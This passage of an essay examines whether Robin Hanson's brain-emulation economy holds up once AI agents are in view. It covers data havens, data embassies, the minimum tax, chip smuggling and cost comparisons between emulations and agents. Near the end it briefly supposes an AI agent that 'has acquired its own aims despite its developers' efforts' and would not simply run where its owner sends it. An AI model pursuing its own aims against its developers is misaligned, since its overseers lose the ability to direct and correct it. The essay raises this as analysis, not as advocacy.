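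HavenCo failed to attract customers. Fluffeh's *The Fall of Data Haven Sealand* quotes an explanation that the platform was physically vulnerable and that governments care little where people store data as long as they can get hold of the people. By avoiding other governments, HavenCo had also put itself at the mercy of Sealand's, which "nationalised" the company in 2003. Social Media Collective's *Why data havens don't work* (2012) reports Grimmelmann's conclusion that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much.

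Emulations would risk more than HavenCo did if their host government turned on them. Sealand could take over HavenCo's servers, but a government that seized an emulation could also copy it and put the copies to work. Hanson thought uploads might worry enough about this to prefer physical bodies, with skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke into them. An emulation choosing a new home would therefore want honest courts, capable police and enforceable rights to processing time, which a place with almost no law doesn't offer. Eckersley and Sandberg think such rights to processing time would make emulation safer.

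Owners have similar worries, even if those looking for cheap labour might be happy for the workers to have no rights. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the hardware for one emulation costs $600 million, and few investors would put that on a platform whose ruler could confiscate it.

One of HavenCo's problems was that its customers lived in ordinary countries, where the police could arrest them. An emulation that owned itself might not have this problem, because if it moved completely, it would leave no body behind to arrest. But the government of its old country would have some power over it, because it would still have clients there, and perhaps savings and other copies of itself.

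HavenCo was only one company, and its host was tiny. It also sold protection that few people needed, whereas a place full of cheap, skilled workers would have customers everywhere. Its failure is good evidence that a haven needs a state's backing, but weak evidence that a prosperous country would fail if it invited emulations in.

### Countries that might take them

Nussbaum points out that a large share of the world's ships are registered in small countries such as Panama and Liberia, which have looser rules on safety, tax and working conditions and earn a good deal from registering ships. Nussbaum argues that if owners can escape regulation with something as large and easy to track as a ship, they should find it easier still with AI.

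A ship can fly a foreign flag and still sail wherever its owner likes, but a data centre stays on one country's land, where the government can send in inspectors or cut off the power. The owner can't change the law that applies to a data centre without moving it or getting the host government's consent.

A few governments have begun to give such consent to each other. A data embassy is a set of servers that one country keeps in another but governs under its own law. In *Data embassies*, Nighat (2026) traces the idea to Estonia, which signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 after years of cyberattacks. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 to attract data embassies, Monaco set up its own in Luxembourg in 2021, and Saudi Arabia proposed a law in April 2025. Nighat describes Bahrain and Saudi Arabia as sellers of sovereignty that hope to earn money and influence by providing neutral ground.

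A country that wanted to keep its emulations could store backups abroad in a data embassy, under its own law. A host that already sold this legal independence might also let foreign companies run emulations with few restrictions.

Such an arrangement is only as reliable as the treaty, the host and the companies that run the equipment. Microsoft helped make Estonia's project work, and Saudi Arabia's plans rely on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. Data centres abroad can also be attacked. In March 2026 drone strikes hit Amazon's data centres in West Asia, and Nighat reports that airports froze and the stock market shut. Emulated workers in those buildings would have stopped too, and any without a backup elsewhere might have been lost.

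Some governments would refuse to host emulations even though hosting them would make their countries richer. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make them less competitive. Costly restrictions can evidently last for decades. But even if a hundred countries refused, emulations could still leave a strict country for one willing host with enough computers.

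### A tax that follows the company

Governments have had to deal with companies that move their profits abroad much as an owner might move emulations. For years multinationals cut their taxes by booking profits in places such as Ireland, the Netherlands and some Caribbean islands. As Inference Magazine notes, treaties are now closing some of these loopholes.

The most ambitious attempt is the global minimum tax. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent on their profits in every country. If a haven collects only 5 percent, the country where the parent company has its headquarters can collect the other 10. If that country does nothing, other countries where the company operates can collect it. The company therefore gains little by moving profits to the haven, and nobody has to force the haven to raise its rate.

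The United States objected to other governments taxing American companies in this way and threatened to retaliate. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from both of these charges. A haven can still impose its own 15 percent tax on an American subsidiary, but if it doesn't, the other governments have agreed not to collect the money through these charges.

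Another exception would matter even more to a company that ran emulations. The rules mainly target profits that move only on paper, so they exempt an amount of profit based on a company's payroll and physical assets in each country. Emulations need physical equipment, so moving them would qualify for this exemption, which is meant for genuine business. The annual allowance for physical assets falls in stages to 5 percent of their value. A company with $600 million of computers in a haven could then shield $30 million of profit a year from the minimum tax.

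A government could adapt the tax's basic method to wages. If its law required $100 a year for an emulated worker and workers in a free wage zone earned $1, the government could charge importers $99 for each year of work they bought from the zone. The zone's workers would have no price advantage in that country, and the government would not have to send inspectors into the zone. The country's own exporters would still lose customers elsewhere unless other large markets imposed the same charge.

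In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects governments to face a similar choice over AI. If each country writes its own rules, companies can exploit the differences or struggle with a patchwork of laws. Groups of countries with similar interests may therefore agree on common rules, but Lancieri also expects differing interests and the size of the stakes to divide countries. Both happened with the minimum tax, when well over a hundred governments cooperated against relocation but one large economy won an exemption for its own companies.

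### Controls on chips and on files

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Export controls like these are the closest existing test of whether a government could keep emulations out of another country, because they limit where powerful computers can go.

Smugglers evade the restrictions. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang also insisted that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang had never before acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were being smuggled into China.

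*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators arguing about who was responsible and questioning Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had allowed it.

Huang's admission shows that smuggling happens, but not how much. Its effect on emulations would depend mostly on how many chips each one needs. If smugglers delivered 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, that could greatly help an AI company, but at 20,000 chips per emulation it would be enough for only five. If better software cut the requirement to 25 chips, the same number of chips could run 4,000 emulations. A control that let this many chips through could therefore keep an emulated workforce out of a country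 for years after the first emulation, but become almost useless once the software improved.

People can use chips in another country without importing them. Mollman reports that lawmakers also worried about Chinese companies renting computing power remotely. An owner who wanted to avoid a strict government could likewise send an emulation's file to rented chips abroad. To prevent this, governments would have to regulate the rental of computers as well as their sale. Nussbaum expects governments to make large technology companies responsible for checking on their customers, as they have done with banks. This would be easy at first, because a customer renting 20,000 chips to run a single program would stand out.

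A government could also try to control the emulations themselves. For example, it could forbid companies to run the country's emulations on foreign computers but let foreigners buy the emulations' work over the internet.

Under such a rule, a company could sell an accountant's work abroad without sending the accountant. The country would keep its exclusive use of the worker and still earn money from foreign clients. But a single smuggled file could be copied to every computer in the destination that can run it, whereas a chip smuggler would have to get 20,000 chips past the border to run one emulation.

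While emulations are expensive, controlling hardware is therefore more promising than controlling files. It also gives the most power to the countries that design and make advanced chips. A small country that invited emulations against the wishes of the United States could lose its supply of new chips and be unable to replace it quickly. If the United States invited emulations, perhaps only China, among countries its size, could threaten it in the same way. So an owner looking for looser laws would have a much better chance of moving emulations from a small, strict country to a large, permissive one than from a large, strict country to a small haven.

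## 2016 to 2026: artificial intelligence as the cheaper tool

An owner with 20,000 chips could use them to run one emulated worker or a very large number of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. By late 2026 companies were selling AI agents, but nobody had built an emulated worker. Anyone setting up a workforce in a permissive country would start with agents and might never have a reason to switch to emulations.

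An employer who hires a tax accountant wants correct tax returns. The accountant's memories and friendships matter only as far as they improve the returns. If software produces equally good returns for less money, the employer has no reason to buy an emulated accountant, however well the emulation works. This substitution argument does not change the mechanism that lowers wages, because copies of a program push down the price of accounting just as copies of a person would.

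Artificial intelligence could become a cheaper tool than whole emulated minds in two ways. Engineers may build capable AI without copying brains before emulation is ready. Or brain research may yield partial emulations that do useful work long before anyone can run a whole person. Owners who later acquire whole emulations may then cut them down to the parts that earn money.

### Five to ten percent in twenty years

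*The Age of Em* assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive. This assumption rests largely on an informal survey that Hanson described in a 2017 talk. He had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, and had noticed no acceleration.

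At that rate, getting all the way to human-level AI would take two to four centuries. Hanson expected emulation within roughly a century, during which AI would cover another 25 to 50 percent of the distance. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post defending the book's premise, he added that he remembered earlier demonstrations that had looked as impressive for their time as the recent ones.

The survey asked researchers to estimate how far their subfields were from human-level ability, which no system had reached, and Hanson then assumed that progress would continue at a constant pace. Researchers tend to know one subfield well, so they could not anticipate a method that would advance many subfields at once. Hanson considered whether a grand theory might make everything easier, but was sceptical. Large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data had much the same effect, with little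 theory behind them.

Taken literally, the survey implied that between 2016 and 2026 AI would cover 2.5 to 5 percent of the distance. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that by 2026 models could complete software tasks that take a professional a full day. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the work is easy to check and needs few new ideas.

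*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Aaronson thinks the singularity has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloads his own dishwasher. The old forecast has held up best for physical work.

Hanson extrapolated past trends cautiously. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, shares some of that instinct but doubts that it still supports predicting a long wait for human-level AI. The assumption that AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive now looks wrong, unless AI stalls for decades while brain research continues.

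### What Hanson says now

For a while Hanson became more confident. In *The Age of Em*, he had estimated an unconditional chance of at least 5 percent that the book's analysis would usefully describe the future. About three years later, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised this to 80 percent.

Old technologies can survive beside new ones, as walking and building with wood have. Hanson argues that an old technology lasts if the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expects brains and programs each to keep doing some of it for a long time. Humans might still lose nearly all their jobs, because computer hardware keeps improving and brain cells don't. But emulations run on the same hardware as the programs they compete with, so he expects them to win back many of the jobs humans had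 lost. Even if emulations earned only 10 percent of world income, he thinks his book on emulations would remain relevant.

He accepted that this would fail if one team found a few key insights and quickly built a system that could do almost everything, a scenario he called "pretty crazy". He expected broad ability to come from the slow accumulation of many specific tools. Events since then fall between these two scenarios. Several companies sell models of similar ability, so no single team holds the technology, but the models are much more general than he expected, since one model can write software, prove theorems and review a contract.

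Hanson also bet that emulations would come before artificial general intelligence built from scratch. Barnett, in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. In autumn 2024, the 71 who had answered gave Hanson a 3 percent chance. On a linked page, forecasters gave him a 1 percent chance of winning another bet, that the GPT language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

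Some of Hanson's later statements depend less on emulation. In a post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects AI to dominate the economy within the next few centuries, perhaps as brain emulations and "perhaps also in more alien forms". His interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution covered human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and a possible pause in innovation lasting several centuries. But he was still giving his talk on *The Age of Em* in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

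### The price of an hour's work

Emulations and AI agents could run on the same chips, as Hanson says, but an emulation would need vastly more of them.

AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but suppose one has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each taking up one byte. The model would take up one terabyte and fit on 16 H100 chips, with some memory left for processing jobs. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate used to estimate that an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, those chips cost $32 an hour. They can also run many jobs at once, because every job uses the same parameters. If 50 jobs share the chips, each costs 64 cents an hour. Copies of an emulation can't share memory to the same extent, because each copy's synapses change as it learns.

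| | One emulation | One installation of the assumed AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 petabytes | 1 terabyte |
| Time to send at 100 gigabits a second | 3.7 days | 80 seconds |
| H100 chips | 20,000 | 16 |
| Power for the chips | 14 megawatts | 11 kilowatts |
| Jobs at once | 1 | 50 |
| Cost per job per hour | $40,000 | $0.64 |

Customers pay more than this because sellers also have to recover the cost of training. But even if an agent cost 100 times as much, an hour of its work would cost $64.

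Cheaper chips reduce the cost of an emulation and an agent in the same proportion, so the emulation remains more expensive by the same ratio. While chips are scarce, an emulation also has to earn at least as much as its 20,000 chips could earn in other uses, such as running 62,500 agents. Running one more emulation becomes worthwhile only when agents already do so much of the work they are good at that another 62,500 would add less value than the emulation. This could happen if some very valuable work remained that no agent could do.

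An hour of an agent's work is worth little if the result is wrong. Let a be the cost of one attempt at a task, v the cost of checking it, and s the share of attempts that succeed. A usable result then costs on average

(a + v) / s

Suppose an AI agent's attempt at a task costs $20, a human expert charges $50 to check it, and half the attempts succeed. Each usable result then costs $140 on average. An emulation that needed eight hours for the same task would cost $320,000 at 2026 prices, or $400 once its running cost had fallen 800-fold to $50 an hour. Even then, an agent that hadn't improved would be cheaper, as would any agent with the same costs that succeeded in more than 17.5 percent of its attempts.

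TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026) reports the opposite claim, that AI costs more than hiring people. By these sums, that can be true where agents usually fail or where checking their work takes an expert nearly as long as doing the job. An employer in that position would hire a human, so expensive AI helps emulations only once emulations cost less than people.

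The formula also assumes somebody can tell a good result from a bad one. Mistakes in a tax return may show up within a year, but mistakes in foreign policy may take decades to show up, and trying again doesn't help if nobody can recognise success. Employers have more reason to care what kind of mind did the work when they can't check the result.

### Useful pieces of a brain

Brain research could also make whole emulations less competitive by advancing AI. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in 2026 that anyone trying to build a whole emulation will produce partial ones first, and that AI developers will use them.

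The argument starts from the premise that some parts of a brain are far easier to study than others, so researchers will have many working pieces long before they can emulate a whole person. A piece could be as small as an accurate model of one neuron over a long period, or a rule by which synapses learn. AI developers have the money and skill to turn such pieces into products. The writer's example is Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

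The writer worries about human extinction. A true emulation would share human values and might help people control more dangerous AI, but emulated pieces of a brain would speed up AI without sharing those values. Solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would therefore do harm, and most projects would end in that range.

People who want to go ahead reply that one closed, well-funded project could keep its partial results secret until it had emulated a whole person. The writer doubts that such a large project could prevent leaks, especially since staff change employers and just knowing that something works helps others repeat it. Supporters also suggest that a more cautious project might copy the brain without trying to understand it, but in practice its engineers would have to test their methods on small pieces, and those methods would also be useful to AI developers.

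Researchers could leave learning out of an emulation. It would then behave like a person for perhaps half a minute, which the writer thinks would make it about as useful as a modern language model. Or they could use machine learning to fill the gaps in their data. That might produce a capable system, but the learning rules taken from machine learning could gradually make it less human.

The writer concedes that maps of the brain's wiring may do more good than harm, since they reveal little about how the brain learns. The writer also concedes that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, but says this is because neuroscience hasn't yet produced much worth borrowing.

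AI progress weakens this case as well as Hanson's. If AI reaches human level without help from brain research, partial emulations can add little benefit or harm. They would matter most if AI stalled at something brains do well, perhaps learning a new job from a few days' experience. A firm could then add the brain's learning rule to an existing model and have its worker without scanning anyone.

Whole emulations would face the same pressure once they existed. An owner would want a worker that concentrates on its task, connects directly to other software and can be switched off without a moral or legal dispute. If engineers could alter an emulation freely, each change toward this would leave less of the person, much as in Bostrom's scenario of minds split into modules, and the product would eventually be specialised software derived from a human mind.

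Hanson avoids this outcome by assuming that emulations are opaque, so their owners can't, for example, combine one person's musical talent with another's memories. He argues reasonably that brains are hard to take apart. The mechanism that lets a worker love her spouse may also make her loyal to her firm, and her ability to picture a room may help her follow an argument, so removing either might ruin her as a worker.

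But it is hard to make an emulation cheap while the brain remains opaque. To run one on 25 chips instead of 20,000, engineers have to find out which details of the brain don't affect its work, and that is largely the knowledge they would need to build a partial emulation. They could leave the brain opaque and wait for cheaper hardware, but if hardware prices halve every two years, an emulation would take about twenty years to match the price of a professional, and AI developers could use that time to improve their own systems.

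### Emulations that build their own replacements

Even if emulation came first, it might not last. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that emulation is not a stable state, because if human researchers can design general AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. On this argument, a world with emulations ends up with general AI unless something permanently stops the research.

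Salamon thought the detour might still be worthwhile, because emulations are relatively predictable and people could prepare for them in advance. A leading project four years ahead of its nearest rival, with emulations running at a thousand times human speed, would have 4,000 years of thinking time to make AI safe. On 2026 hardware, which limits emulations to about five times human speed, it would have 20 years. Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first, since better computers, scans and brain models would all speed up brain-like AI too.

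Hanson had heard a stronger version of this objection, that AI would follow within hours of the first emulations. In *Researcher Returns Diminish* he supposes that emulations arrive with 150 years of AI progress still to go. At today's pace, the economy would double ten times in that period. If AI research speeds up only as much as everything else, the same progress would also take ten doublings in an economy of emulations, which is ten months if that economy doubles every month. Fast emulations would experience at least ten centuries in those months, long enough for a whole era of history.

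Hanson's critics imagine a million superb researchers, each running a million times faster than a human. They calculate that this would be a hundred billion times today's research effort, enough to finish three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. Hanson answers that such a team would cost as much as a trillion ordinary emulations, so the economy would first have to grow a great deal. He adds that, in some measured cases, progress has risen only with the square root of the number of researchers.

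Cost is a much better answer than diminishing returns. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, so even if progress grew only with the square root of research effort, the team would finish three centuries of work in about eight hours. The first emulations, however, could not form such a team. If every chip in the world at the end of 2026 ran emulated AI researchers at five times human speed, they would do the work of about 10,000 people. That is ten times the thousand researchers the critics assume, so by the square-root rule progress would be only about three times faster.

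Given how advanced AI was by late 2026, though, far less than 150 years of work probably remains. Emulated researchers might finish it in only a few years, and AI systems that do research already cost a tiny fraction as much. A country that refused emulations would then lose only the growth its rivals achieved before the work was finished, which could be very little if the first emulations were few and slow.

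### Who would still want an emulation

Some customers want a human even if software can do the job. RethinkX's *Aren't there uniquely human jobs that no machine could ever do?* accepts that this may be true of some political, ceremonial and companionship roles, but says the world doesn't need four billion people in them. Other jobs exist because clients prefer to explain what they want to a person. *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* expects even these to shrink as clients get used to dealing with AI directly. It is also unclear whether customers who want a human would accept an emulation, since a family hiring a nurse for a dying parent, for example, may want someone who can hold the parent's hand.

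A better reason to use emulations is that the original person's values are known. A government might trust one experienced judge more than any AI, and run copies of that judge to audit decisions that nobody else can check. The cost could be acceptable, because a few hundred judges might oversee millions of agents. But the copies would share the judge's character only if the emulation were accurate, and small errors in plasticity could change their character over time. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, emulations have no clear advantage over AI for understanding human values. Shulman's forgetful inspectors could also be AIs, since an operator can restore an AI to an earlier state too. But two rival governments would need to trust the inspector's motives, and each might find that easier with an emulation of a colleague it had known for thirty years.

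The law could create demand too. A state might require a person to sign a building's safety certificate, sit on a jury or go to prison if a company breaks the rules. If it recognised emulations as persons, they could fill these roles. But recognition would also bring rights. Mark Bahner, a reader commenting at Econlib (2016), saw this as the biggest flaw in Hanson's book. He argued that an emulated brain would first demand the same treatment as every other human, leaving no business case for making one. Hanson's example of a contract lawyer shows that a free emulation can still be profitable. But she has to be cheaper than the alternatives, which is hard if they include an AI agent that works without wages or rights.

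Finally, some people may want to be emulated so that they can go on living. Someone who is dying may see an emulation as a way to survive, and would pay for it instead of earning a living by it. At 2026 prices, the running costs would use up the income from $7 billion invested at 5 percent. After an 800-fold fall in prices, $9 million would be enough. AI that made investors richer would increase this demand while removing the demand for emulated workers.

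Such people would resemble wealthy retirees more than migrant labourers. They wouldn't drive down anyone's wages or make a country grow much faster, but they would compete with everyone else for chips and electricity. They would care a great deal about the law, since a government could delete them, copy them or tax away the savings that kept them running.

### The five claims with AI in place of people

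The claim that copyable workers can do most work more cheaply than humans applies whether or not those workers are people. AI agents are making it true for much of the work done at a computer. Physical work still requires robots, as it would have with emulations.

The claim about growth also applies to AI, with the same limits from factories, power stations and essential tasks that machines can't yet do. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Most forecasters expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the years to 2030. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year. The survey ran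 from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so it missed most of 2026's progress. If growth does stay at 2.5 percent, the economy would take 28 years to double, and a neighbour that banned AI would fall behind slowly.

If growth does speed up, countries will find AI as hard to refuse as emulations, and perhaps harder, because using it doesn't require killing a volunteer to scan a brain or deciding whether the result may vote. When a model's file goes abroad, the country doesn't lose a resident worker, as it could with an emulation, though a company may lose its exclusive use of the model. If a country rents its AI from a foreign company, that company or its government can cut off access.

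The claim that workers or their owners would leave the country now depends almost entirely on the owners. An emulation might flee a cruel law, or refuse to move because its friends were staying, but an AI agent normally runs wherever its owner sends it, unless it has acquired its own aims despite its developers' efforts. Moving an agent would also be much easier than moving an emulation, since the file takes little more than a minute to send and the new host needs only 16 chips.

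AI agents are in one respect harder to control than emulations, because a hidden installation would draw only about as much power as nine or ten American homes. A smuggled shipment of 100,000 chips could run five emulations or more than 300,000 agents. But training a leading model still takes a very large data centre, so a government can watch who makes the best models more easily than who runs them.

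Other parts of the emulation debate matter much less when the worker isn't a person. Hanson's argument about selection depended on finding people who would accept a hard life, which a company that copies an AI doesn't need to do. A minimum wage for agents would protect nobody unless they had interests of their own. A tax on copies wouldn't take money from poor workers, because AI agents earn no wages. It would fall on the agents' owners and their customers, and a government could use the money to support the people the agents replace.
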